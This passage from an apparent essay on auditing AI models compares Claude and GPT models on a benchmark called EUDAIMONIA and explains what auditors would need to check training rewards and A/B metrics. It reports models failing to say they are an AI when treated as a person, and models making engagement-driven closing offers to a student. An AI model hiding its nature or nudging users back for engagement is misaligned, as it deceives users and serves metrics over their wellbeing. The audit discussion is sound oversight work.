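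EUDAIMONIA offers only a rough comparison, because its rules are not Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Claude Opus 5.5 broke more of its rules than GPT-6 Astra, although Anthropic's standard is more explicit about engagement. But on the rule that a model should make clear it is an AI when someone treats it as a person, Claude models failed 36% of the time on average and GPT models 67%.

None of these checks would show why Noor gets the offers. Both documents describe how a model should behave, and a company can follow them in training and still pick whichever of two acceptable versions brings more people back. To rule that out, an auditor would need to see what the company rewarded in training, which metrics decided its A/B tests, and which versions it rejected. If the company had also run a trial without the closing offers, the auditor could ask for the students' marks as well as their message counts.
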